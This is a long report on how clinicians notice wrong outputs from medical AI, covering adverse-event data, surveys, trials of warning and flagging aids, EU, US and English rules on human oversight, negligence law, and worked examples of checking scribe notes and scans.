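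Integra is right about what the reports can prove. They rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25. For increased use alone to explain that rise, surgeons would have had to use the system about nine times as often, and nobody has published the number of operations. That would be a large increase, but use of a newly promoted product can grow quickly. Lawsuits can also prompt further reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident.

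Acclarent's description of the machine learning gives another reason to doubt AI's role. The company said it identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates the shortest path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Showing an instrument's position is the basic job of any navigation system, and TruDi did it before 2021. A wrong position could therefore come from the tracking equipment or from poor alignment between the patient and the scan. To find the cause, investigators would need recordings of where the system showed the instrument, independent evidence of its actual position, and the software version in use.

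The uncertainty doesn't rule out a fault in the product either. The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, which is the main thing a reporting system can provide.

Reuters also counted 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. In 16 others, users of Medtronic's implanted heart monitors said the AI had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one, and that some of the rest were data display problems. Medtronic was judging its own product, but people who report AI errors can also be wrong.

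### When touch contradicts the screen

In *The AI Adverse Event Problem Nobody Is Talking About*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, the surgeon Zain Khalpey describes catching a navigation error during an operation. The screen showed a clear path through the patient's sinuses, but the guide wire met resistance, as if it were about to go through bone. Khalpey stopped, withdrew the instrument and checked its position with fluoroscopy, a form of live X-ray, which showed that the screen was wrong.

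Touch was useful here because it didn't depend on the software and was available at the same moment the screen was wrong. Resistance only had to be a reason to stop, because the X-ray then showed whether touch or the screen was right. Radiologists reading a mammogram have no similar independent check, since they look at the same image the program analyzes.

Khalpey's account is weak evidence about a particular product. Khalpey doesn't identify the device, the hospital or the date, and describes a sinus operation, an unusual setting for a cardiac surgeon. The story appears in an opinion piece arguing for a registry of AI incidents. It is more useful as an illustration of how a surgeon can notice an error than as a documented case.

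It also shows a gap in official reporting. Because no patient was hurt, FDA rules would not have required a hospital to report what happened to anyone. Khalpey proposes a confidential registry modelled on aviation's, where pilots can report near misses without fear of punishment.

### ECRI's survey of safety leaders

ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, has run a free and confidential reporting network for device problems since 1972. Its staff investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. In August 2026, ECRI expanded the network to cover AI errors explicitly, including those caught before they reach a patient. This fills part of the gap in MAUDE, but reporting is voluntary.

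ECRI also published a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. It asked whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading:

| Answer | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 31% | 38 |
| No | 34% | 42 |
| Unsure | 35% | 43 |

Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

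The most informative figure is the 35% who were unsure. Their job is mostly to know what goes wrong in their organisation, yet they were about as likely to be unsure as to answer yes or to answer no. The 34% who said no are hard to interpret. Some may work where AI is rare, since even ambient scribes, the tools respondents encountered most often, were familiar to only 37%. Others may work where clinicians don't notice errors, or correct them without telling the safety department.

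The survey can't show how often AI is wrong. A respondent who saw one bad output in a year counts the same as one who saw a hundred, and people worried about AI errors may be more likely to respond.

### How clinicians say they notice

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* reports a trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey had noticed hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. The hallucinations included medicines, drug allergies, blood pressure readings and smoking status that nobody had discussed. One doctor complained that the scribe had "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

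The 47% may be low. Physicians in the Davis pilot found hallucinations in 11.5% of the drafts they rated. At that rate, a clinician who used a scribe for 20 notes would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one draft with a hallucination. Either this scribe was better than the one at Davis, or many of the staff had barely used it, or some had signed notes with invented details without noticing.

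Specialists tend to describe noticing errors by reading the scans themselves. In interviews for *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence*, clinicians recalled finding coronary artery disease on heart scans that the AI had reported as normal or low risk. One of the patients later had bypass surgery. When these clinicians disagreed with the software, they doubted it before they doubted themselves, because the technology was new. Participants in Schlicker and colleagues' heart sound experiment, who had been told that their AI was 96% accurate, doubted themselves first.

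Interviews of this kind can only collect cases in which the clinician caught the AI's error. If the clinician and the AI both overlooked a narrowed artery, the clinician would not know there was an error to describe.

Doctors with less training in reading images are less able to check the AI's answer. The primary care doctors in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* gained confidence in a chest X-ray program when its output matched their own reading or the radiologist's report. The radiologist's report is a good independent check, but a match with the doctor's own reading is weaker evidence because the doctor and the program may have missed the same faint shadow.

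In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 interviewees worried about AI answers that are wrong but sound confident. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually leaves clues, such as a question missing from the history or uncertainty in the doctor's voice. The surgeon feared that a junior doctor might not feel able to question a confident-sounding answer from AI.

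No academic survey seems to have asked clinicians directly how they recognise a wrong output and how sure they are that they would notice one. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* comes close, but it measured clinicians' confidence in the AI's recommendations, not in their ability to spot its errors. Of the 22 acute care clinicians who had used AI, 17 were confident or moderately confident in its recommendations.

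The nearest figure is from Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, in which 73% of clinicians were somewhat or very confident that they could judge whether an AI's answer was clinically valid without consulting an outside source. But 77% said they verify AI answers, mostly with trusted databases or by following the links provided. Wolters Kluwer sells UpToDate, one of the databases the clinicians named, so it benefits if clinicians believe that AI answers need checking.

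Nobody tested whether the confident 73% were right about themselves. In the patient message experiment, physicians missed two thirds of the planted errors on average and mostly trusted the drafts, which suggests that many of the 73% were overconfident.

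## Trials of ways to help clinicians catch errors

Clinicians who overestimate how well they can judge an AI's answer may need help to catch its errors. Having clinicians decide before seeing the AI's answer did little in the tests with mammograms and heart sounds. Other aids display a warning that the answer may be wrong, an explanation of the answer, or flags on doubtful sentences and missing facts. These aids work only if they point to the right outputs and the clinician acts on them. Several studies have tested only whether the aids point to the right outputs.

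### Warnings about accuracy

In their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues tested warnings. Seventy-two doctors, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had again planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light.

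According to the trial's registration, three language models each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if it reached 100%. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which had also given the recommendation.

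Suppose ChatGPT's test accuracy is 85% and the models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 40%. The average is 75%, which is below the test accuracy, so the light turns red. If the lowest rating had been 75%, the average would have been 87% and the light orange. Most sound recommendations would probably get an orange light too, since a single rating of 99% prevents a green one.

Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the first trial, the planted errors had lowered the average score by 11.6 points, so the warnings may have offset much of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. Doctors also saw both warnings together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The accuracy figure might even do harm if it is high, as the advertised 96%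 may have done in the heart sound experiment.

The rating can also be wrong, and this is probably more likely in practice than it was in the trial. The researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the flawed text may well have contradicted GPT-5.1's own answer to the case. In ordinary use, the model makes the errors itself and may approve them when it acts as a rater. The other two models may also approve them if the case misleads all three.

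In an invented example, 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and doctors catch 5 of them without a rating. With a rating, they catch 90% of the wrong recommendations that have a red light, but only 20% of those with a reassuring one. If the light turns red for 8 of the 10, doctors catch between seven and eight. If it turns red for only 3, they catch about four, which is fewer than the five they catch without a rating. A red light on sound advice can also lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

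### Explanations

An AI's explanation could help clinicians notice an error by giving them something specific to disagree with. In *Study cautions radiologists not to over-rely on AI tools for diagnosis*, Duboust describes a 2024 experiment in which 220 US physicians, some in radiology and others in internal or emergency medicine, read chest X-rays with AI advice. The AI explained its advice either by highlighting part of the X-ray or by showing images from similar past cases.

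| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted area | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar past cases | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Highlighting mainly seems to have made physicians more willing to agree with the AI. Paul Yi, one of the researchers, said that physicians quickly trusted highlighted areas even when the AI was wrong. Highlighting still gives the better average accuracy unless the AI is wrong in more than three-quarters of cases, and it saved time when the advice was correct. A hospital that compared only average accuracy would choose highlighting, although it didn't help physicians catch errors.

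Heatmaps worked better in the Milan mammography experiment, but they came in a later round, so practice may have helped too. A highlight might also make an error easier to spot when it falls on tissue that a specialist can see is normal than on an ambiguous shadow.

More recently, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others got advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats, with its own mistakes left in.

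| Format of the advice | Cases GPT-4 got right (of 20) | Radiologists' gain over having no AI | How often they followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 15 | 5.0 points | 25% to 31% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a reason | 13 (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

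Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors. The table supports this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They were more accurate because GPT-4 was right in one more case and because they were more likely to follow it when it was right. They were still more accurate after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but the reasoning made no significant difference in the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

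The list may have done badly because it looked complete. In one case, a woman had tumours in her liver and a mass in an eye that had been blind for years. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had started in the eye. GPT-4 listed metastatic carcinoma, lymphoma, an inflammatory disease, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, in that order, so a radiologist had to think of a sixth possibility. However, in 3 of the 7 cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list. Each format had only four to seven wrong answers, and these differed between formats, so a few unusually convincing mistakes could also explain much of the gap.

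Step-by-step reasoning has a more basic limit. Whenever GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong in this format, its explanation was wrong too, so a radiologist couldn't find the error by comparing the two. They had to compare the explanation with the scan, which takes much the same skill as reading the scan alone. The explanation for a correct answer can also overstate the evidence. In the eye case, GPT-4 headed one step "Pathological Confirmation", though the history records only that surgeons had removed the eye to relieve symptoms and obtain tissue.

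A review of AI in medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### CARE's flags on summaries

Software can point to the sentences that need checking in AI-written text. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares a summary with its source, which may be a conversation or a patient's record. A language model, GPT-5-mini, grades each summary sentence five times as supported, partly supported or unsupported. Sentences with a low average grade get a red flag. The model also grades each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it. A blue flag marks source sentences that seem important but missing from the summary.

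The researchers chose the cut-offs by running the system on summaries in which a stronger model, GPT-5, had already labelled the errors. They wanted at most 15% of summaries to contain an unflagged hallucination. With 100 labelled summaries, the method picks the cut-off that produces the fewest flags while leaving an unflagged hallucination in no more than 14. It allows 14 rather than 15 because it also counts the next, unseen summary as a failure. For omissions, they wanted no more than 15% of those in a document to go unflagged, on average.

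These guarantees hold on average and only for documents like those in the labelled set. They cover only errors that GPT-5 detected. In a small check, the system flagged 88% of the sentences that clinicians had labelled as hallucinated.

In one example, a summary of a visit by a 58-year-old man with heart failure, CARE flagged 6 of the 33 sentences, including the two that GPT-5 had labelled as unsupported. One of these told the patient to monitor his blood pressure and report changes. The other four flags were false alarms. CARE also flagged 6 of the 38 turns in the conversation, including both true omissions. One was that he had no vision problems after cataract surgery. A clinician could check these 12 items in a minute or two. But in long hospital records, the system had to flag 62% to 66% of the source sentences to meet its target, so a clinician would still have to read most of the record.

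Three clinicians then tested the flags in 75 reviews. Flags were randomly added to some documents and not others. The clinicians marked important information missing from the summary, then edited the text.

| | Without flags (38 reviews) | With flags (37 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions marked by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions marked by the clinician or the software | 50.4% | 79.0% |
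| Hallucinated sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Fall in the omission rate after editing | About 12 points | About 12 points |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Bedi and colleagues emphasise that the share of omissions covered rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but they counted an omission as covered if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose by about 10 points, which could be chance. The edited summaries improved by about the same amount with or without flags.

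False alarms may partly explain this. Reviews with flags had about 25 omission flags on average, of which only four or five (17.7%) were correct. The clinicians' own marks were no more precise (15.2%), which suggests that they disagreed with GPT-5 about what belongs in a summary. They might have sensibly rejected some of GPT-5's "omissions". One clinician also rewrote most summaries from scratch, so the flags were of little use to them.

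The flags didn't clearly help with hallucinations either. Clinicians changed more hallucinated sentences when they had flags, but they edited 51% of the flagged ones and 58% of the unflagged ones. The study had only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, and relied on GPT-5 to score the edited summaries, so it can't rule out a real benefit. It does show that finding more omissions doesn't automatically make a summary more complete.

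### Asking a second model what is missing

Fox and colleagues think that AI checkers do little better than chance on omissions because language models work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a missing fact leaves no text to relate. A checker can compare an invented allergy in a note with the transcript, but if a real allergy is missing, the note has no sentence to compare. Asking the question eight times or letting another program rewrite the instructions didn't solve this.

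In the first of two methods for finding omissions, a model extracts the important facts from the transcript, typically about 39, without seeing the note. A second pass removes weak or repeated facts and grades how serious it would be to omit each one. The model then checks the note for each remaining fact, rather than answering a single question about what is missing, and the software flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

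The final rule for flagging notes strongly affects how many omissions are caught. With the same verdicts on the same notes, and at the same rate of false alarms, flagging notes by the share of listed facts they contained caught 7.6% of those with an omission, while flagging any missing critical fact caught 20.6%. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes the share, so complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%.

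The second method puts the listing and checking into one long instruction and gives the model room to reason. On the full test set, the two methods did as follows:

| | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | Cost per note | What the clinician gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | $0.45 | The missing fact and its importance |
| One instruction | 36.9% | 6.2% | $0.05 | A score |

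The list helped more when each fact was checked separately. An ordinary checking model ranked the complete note above the flawed one in 57% of pairs. This rose to 63% when the researchers gave it the list but still asked for a single overall score, and to 79% when each fact was checked separately.

Suppose that 150 of a clinic's 1,000 notes have an important omission, which is close to the rate in the scribe audits. The first method would flag about 60 notes, 37 of them correctly. But 113 of the 940 unflagged notes would still have an omission, or 12%, compared with 15% of all notes before the check. With the second method, about 11% of unflagged notes would have one. Clinicians would therefore have good reason to look again at a flagged note, but little reason to trust a note more because it wasn't flagged.

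The methods raised many more false alarms on notes from commercial scribes. The separate steps flagged 22.4% of notes in which the researchers' panel had verified no error, and the single instruction flagged 44.2%. Some of these flags may have been right, because the panel used a strict standard for what counts as an error. After the researchers reset the single instruction's cut-off for commercial scribes' notes, it caught 32.2% of notes with a verified omission, with 5.2% false alarms. A clinic that bought such a checker would need to set the cut-off on its own notes and then include it in routine monitoring.

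### Learning from old summaries

The hardest part of finding omissions is deciding what a summary should have included. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) base this on what doctors chose to include in the short account of a hospital stay that they write when a patient leaves. For 5,000 stays, the researchers used GPT-5-mini to label whether each sentence in the patient's other notes was included in that account. They then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a doctor would include.

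To check an AI-written summary, the trained model ranks every sentence in the record by importance. A language model then compares the top 100 with the summary, and the software lists those that the summary doesn't cover. This takes 18 to 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents. Using a language model to rate the importance of every sentence took 1.6 to 1.7 times as long and cost about six times as much.

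Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked suggestions for each of 25 hospital stays, without knowing which system had produced them:

| | OmitEHR | Language model judging every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician (of 250) | 141 | 83 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 | 17 |
| Confirmed by at least one, per summary | 5.6 | 3.3 |

The difference between the first two rows is large. When one clinician considered a suggestion a meaningful omission, the other disagreed half the time. The clinicians hadn't treated these patients, and they read a short AI-written background to each suggestion, which may have made the suggestion seem more important. The review included no deliberately unimportant sentences, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would have approved unimportant ones.

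These results show how many of the suggestions were useful, but not how many omissions the system missed. The system checks only the 100 top-ranked sentences, and in a separate test these included, on average, 52% of the sentences that doctors had drawn on for their own accounts. Hospital notes are repetitive, so a fact in a lower-ranked sentence may also appear in the top 100, but the system will probably still miss many omissions.

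Because the model learns from doctors, it also learns their habits. If doctors at a hospital rarely mention a patient's difficulty in swallowing tablets, for example, the model will rank sentences about it low and seldom report them as missing. The method also needs many earlier summaries and records to learn from. Lin and colleagues tested it only on hospital summaries from one medical centre. An ambient scribe would need a version trained on conversations and the notes that clinicians wrote after them.

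### Links from the note to its source

A simpler aid is to let the clinician click on a sentence in the note and see or hear where it came from. A clinician who followed the link from the invented examination in the telephone consultation would find the patient describing a rash and see that nobody had examined the patient. A link could also expose a wrong dose or a spouse's transplant recorded as the patient's. It couldn't expose an omission, because a missing sentence has no link. To catch omissions, the software would have to highlight parts of the conversation that no sentence in the note refers to, much as CARE does.

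The available evidence comes from related uses. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that connect facts in a question with the same facts in an AI's answer, and people checked answers to arithmetic and reading problems faster with them. But the paper cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate. The developers of a tool described in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) began to show the source data with every summary. They say this makes errors easier to identify, but they present it as a design improvement, not as the result of a trial with clinicians.

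Links can also reassure people who never open them. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which examines AI answers to clinical questions, warns that readers often treat a citation as proof, even though it may point to a whole article or a long section of a guideline. It recommends short word-for-word quotations instead, which a reader can check immediately. Even then, the quoted words may not appear in the source or may not support the claim.

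Checking every link would take too long for most clinics. Checking 30 statements at ten seconds each would take five minutes, while reading a typical emergency department draft takes about 45 seconds. Most clinicians would probably click only on statements they doubted, and they have little reason to doubt an error that reads fluently. The links also stop working if the organisation deletes the recording.

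### How the aids compare

The table below leaves out links, for which the evidence is weakest. A dash means that the results above include no figure.

| Aid | Effect on errors | False alarms | Time | Tested on clinicians' final decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Reasoning score 7.6 points higher | – | – | Yes, on written cases |
| Highlighted area on an X-ray | 23.6% accuracy on wrong advice (26.1% with similar cases) | – | Faster when the AI was right | Yes |
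| Step-by-step reasoning | Wrong advice followed about as often as with little or no explanation | – | – | Yes, on published cases |
| CARE | No clear change in omissions after editing | 82% of omission flags | No added time | Yes, on edited summaries |
| Fact-by-fact checking | 24.6% to 36.9% of notes with an omission flagged | 2.7% to 6.2% of complete notes | – | No |
| OmitEHR | 5.6 confirmed omissions per summary | 44% of suggestions rejected by both clinicians | 18 to 20 seconds of computing | No |

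The false-alarm figures can't be ranked against each other because the one for fact-by-fact checking measures wrongly flagged notes, while those for the other two systems measure wrong suggestions. OmitEHR also looks more precise than CARE partly because its suggestions counted as correct if either of two clinicians approved them, and the clinicians saw only its ten best.

Of the four aids tested on clinicians' decisions, only the warnings produced a result suggesting that clinicians caught more errors. Researchers planted the errors in that trial, and none of the studies followed patients. The strongest figures for AI-written text measure what the software found before any clinician decided how to respond.

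The information in a flag may matter as much as the number of errors found. Suppose a clinician needs 30 seconds to check a flag that names a missing allergy, but two minutes to reread a transcript when the flag gives only a low score. In the clinic with 1,000 notes, checking the flags from the separate steps would then take half an hour and find 37 omissions, or less than a minute per omission. Checking the flags from the single instruction would find 55 omissions but take more than three and a half hours, or about four minutes per omission.

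## What rules ask of the clinician who checks, and how the work can be arranged

Every aid that helps a clinician check the AI still takes some of the clinician's time, and somebody has to provide that time. Official rules in the EU, the US and England assign different shares of the responsibility to the maker, the hospital and the clinician.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, places most of its duties on the maker. The maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must also enable them to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and "to remain aware" of automation bias, the only bias the article names.

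Making clinicians aware of automation bias may not help much, since a warning didn't stop them from following wrong advice in the chest X-ray experiment mentioned earlier. The AI's maker also controls only some of the causes of this bias, because it can redesign a screen but can't lengthen appointments.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk, it must tell the maker and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately. Like the American reporting deadlines, the duties to report and suspend use start only once somebody has noticed a problem.

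The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. In cancer screening, six months would be too short. At Johns Hopkins, half of the missed cancers that surfaced within a year took 239 days or longer to do so. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months might be unable to tell what the program had shown the radiologist.

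Neither article specifies how a doctor should check a scan, how long to spend on it or what share of errors to catch. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, *Article 14* requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for a diagnosis.

None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk AI in regulated products. A recent amendment took machinery out of the high-risk rules but left medical devices in, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*.

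The rules may change again before then. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making the EU's medical device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). CPME, a European doctors' organisation, warned in *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026) that changes to the AI Act could remove safeguards such as human oversight.

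On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove requirements that appear in both sets of rules. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee still wants health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. The full Parliament should vote in mid-December, and negotiations with member states would follow.

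### American guidance on decision support

In the US, whether the FDA regulates a program depends partly on whether clinicians can check it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains four legal criteria, and a program that meets all of them isn't a medical device. The program must not analyse images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. Finally, it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the program.

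Software that analyzes a scan always counts as a medical device. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against a program that only turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary and diagnosis, but it does intend to enforce them if the program also analyzes the scan.

The FDA also treats software for critical, time-sensitive decisions as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency doesn't define "time-critical". The criterion depends on the software's intended task, not the doctor's schedule, even though a doctor with eight minutes per patient may also have no time for a review.

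For the last criterion, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and tested the program. The program should also show the clinician when data are missing, corrupted or unexpected. That would help a doctor notice that a program had recommended a drug without a kidney test result. It would help much less when the program had all the right data and still produced a wrong recommendation.

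The guidance isn't binding, and it advises makers, not clinicians. The criterion concerns what the maker intends the software to allow, and the FDA doesn't ask for evidence that clinicians actually review anything. Yet a program that meets all four criteria reaches doctors without FDA review. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, wrong advice misled even doctors trained to question AI answers.

### English guidance on ambient scribes

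NHS England's guidance is the clearest about what the individual clinician should do. It tells clinicians to check every AI-drafted note before anyone relies on it, and organisations to audit notes and monitor the scribe themselves.

Scribes typically don't count as medical devices under UK rules, according to Preston and colleagues, and 24 suppliers are on the health service's register of self-certified products. Some clinicians reportedly use scribes that their organisation doesn't oversee. These clinicians may still check the notes, but nobody does the organisation's share of the work.

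| | Maker | Hospital or practice | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (medical devices from August 2028) | Make effective oversight possible | Provide competent, supported overseers; monitor; suspend use and report | No separate duty in Articles 14 and 26 |
| FDA guidance (software outside device rules) | Enable the clinician to review the basis for the advice | None | Expected to rely on their own judgement |
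| NHS England guidance (scribes) | Monitor the product | Audit notes and collect separate monitoring data | Review and approve every note |

### Negligence

A patient harmed by a wrong output may sue, whatever these rules require. In *When AI gets it wrong*, an article for the British Orthopaedic Association, Mundy (2026) imagines a program that misses an early lung cancer on a CT scan. The clinician relies on the program without looking at the scan, and the cancer becomes incurable.

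Mundy, an orthopaedic surgeon with a master's degree in medical law, explains that an AI system can't be liable under English law. Responsibility falls on the clinician, the organisation that deployed the system and possibly the manufacturer. Mundy thinks uncritical reliance on AI is unlikely to meet the required standard of care. Software developers typically don't owe individual patients a direct duty of care, though patients may have a claim if a company ignored a known defect.

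English courts judge a doctor's conduct mainly by whether a responsible body of doctors would accept it as proper, a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that this body's opinion must withstand logical analysis. A department where everyone signed off AI results without looking at the scans therefore could not use that custom as a defence if a judge found that it could not withstand such analysis.

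The patient must also show that the failure caused the harm. In Mundy's example, that means showing that a proper reading would more likely than not have found the cancer in time to make a difference. If the tumour was so faint that most competent radiologists would have missed it, the claim could fail even though the clinician never looked. This could happen, since radiologists at Johns Hopkins found only half of the known cancers that the mammography program hadn't marked.

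A clinician who examines the scan carefully and agrees with the AI's wrong all-clear is in a much better legal position, because an error that a competent doctor could make isn't automatically negligent. But the final report may look the same whether or not the clinician examined the scan carefully. Mundy advises clinicians to review and document AI outputs. A short record of what the clinician saw before opening the AI result would be better evidence of a careful examination than a signature.

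The same legal test should apply to a clinician who overrides a correct warning. Suppose a radiologist dismisses a spot the AI marked as a possible cancer, believing it is a blood vessel, and it turns out to be cancer. The court would ask whether a responsible body of radiologists could have dismissed it on the same evidence.

A clinician who disagrees with a very accurate tool is usually wrong, as in the earlier example of 1,000 cases, so the patient's lawyer could argue that the radiologist should at least have asked a colleague. The defence could reply that most marks in screening are false alarms, and that acting on them all would harm many healthy people. Nobody can be sure how courts will weigh these arguments. Mundy cites a recent consultation by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which works on how English law applies to new technology, as a sign that the law needs clarifying.

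Fear of being sued probably pushes radiologists toward acting on the AI's marks. Dismissing a true mark leaves a record that can later be used against the radiologist, while acting on a false one usually leads to another scan and no lawsuit. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said that, for legal reasons, they would follow up marks they doubted. Liability may thus give clinicians a reason to check the AI, but it can also stop them from acting on their own judgment when they think the AI is wrong.

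### The argument over reviewing scribe notes

Preston and colleagues argue that making clinicians responsible for checking notes shouldn't count as controlling the risk. In their account, a doctor who used to write the note now evaluates one drafted by the AI scribe, often after the patient has left. Most drafts are broadly accurate, so the doctor learns to expect a good one and reads it more quickly. A slow, careful review also seems to waste the time the employer paid to save.

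They doubt that training or accountability can fix this, citing research from several industries. A doctor who knows the rules and fears the consequences still can't recall a detail from six patients ago. The doctor may then be accountable for text they didn't write and couldn't properly check.

Some of the review work may also fall to people who know less about the visit. If the note records a tentative plan as definite, a secretary or another doctor may have to reconcile it with the actual orders without having heard the conversation. This is plausible, but Preston and colleagues present no new data, and somebody would have to measure how often it happens.

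Review does catch many errors, including most of the significant ones in the speech recognition notes mentioned earlier. Clinicians who write notes without AI also make mistakes, as Fox and colleagues' audit showed, and in most clinics nobody reviews those notes.

Preston and colleagues concede that review may succeed in many cases, but say this doesn't make it dependable. This matters when a hospital estimates its risk. If it assumes that clinicians catch 95% of errors but they catch only two thirds, nearly seven times as many errors end up in the record as it expects.

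The second point is a good reason not to abandon scribes just because review is imperfect, but it doesn't show that review is good enough. A scribe might write better notes than a tired doctor and still put a dangerous kind of error into the record that the doctor would never have made alone.

Preston and colleagues would rather change the task than ask clinicians to try harder. An AI scribe could only organise what the patient said and leave the doctor to write the diagnosis and plan. This would take longer, but they point out that doctors partly work out what they think by writing, and that trainees learn to reason that way.

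### A note from a morning appointment

An invented example illustrates how timing affects a check. A family doctor sees 20 patients in a day, for 15 minutes each. At 9:15 a woman complains of dizziness, and the doctor says they might stop one of her blood pressure tablets if her readings stay low. In the scribe's draft, this becomes an instruction to stop the tablet.

The quickest good check is for the doctor to read the drafted plan aloud before the patient leaves. This takes about a minute per patient, or 20 minutes over a day with 20 patients. If the doctor said "might" and the draft changed it, the doctor will probably notice, having just said it, and the patient can object too. But the draft has to be ready before the consultation ends, and some AI scribes don't deliver it in time.

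The doctor could instead read the full draft right after the patient leaves. At two minutes per note, this adds 40 minutes to the day, and each patient waits a little longer. The doctor still remembers the conversation well, but the patient is no longer there to correct anything.

If the doctor waits until six o'clock to read the notes, it still takes 40 minutes, but 19 other conversations have followed. Stopping a tablet is sensible advice for a dizzy patient, so the sentence raises no suspicion. The doctor would now need the recording to check it, but replaying all 20 consultations would take five hours, so they can realistically listen only to passages they already doubt.

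A week later, a pharmacist sees that the note says to stop the tablet while the prescription is still active. The pharmacist can tell that something is wrong, but not which version is right, and has to call the doctor, who may no longer remember. If the practice has deleted the recording, the pharmacist may also have to call the patient, who may have stopped taking the tablet by then.

It would also help if the doctor recorded an independent opinion before opening the draft, by typing a one-line plan such as "recheck pressure in two weeks, then consider stopping". At 30 seconds each, 20 plans would take 10 minutes a day. The doctor can compare the draft with the plan as easily in the evening as in the morning, but this helps catch errors only in what the plan covers.

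### A scan from the same day

At 10:00 that day, another patient has a chest CT at the hospital. A program finds no suspicious nodules, but the scan shows a small one. The result is ready before the radiologist opens the scan.

The hospital can hide the program's result until the radiologist has read the scan and recorded an opinion. This adds little reading time if the radiologist was going to read the whole scan anyway. Recording an opinion and comparing it with the program's might take 30 seconds per scan, or 20 minutes for 40 scans. Hiding the result also loses any time the program would have saved.

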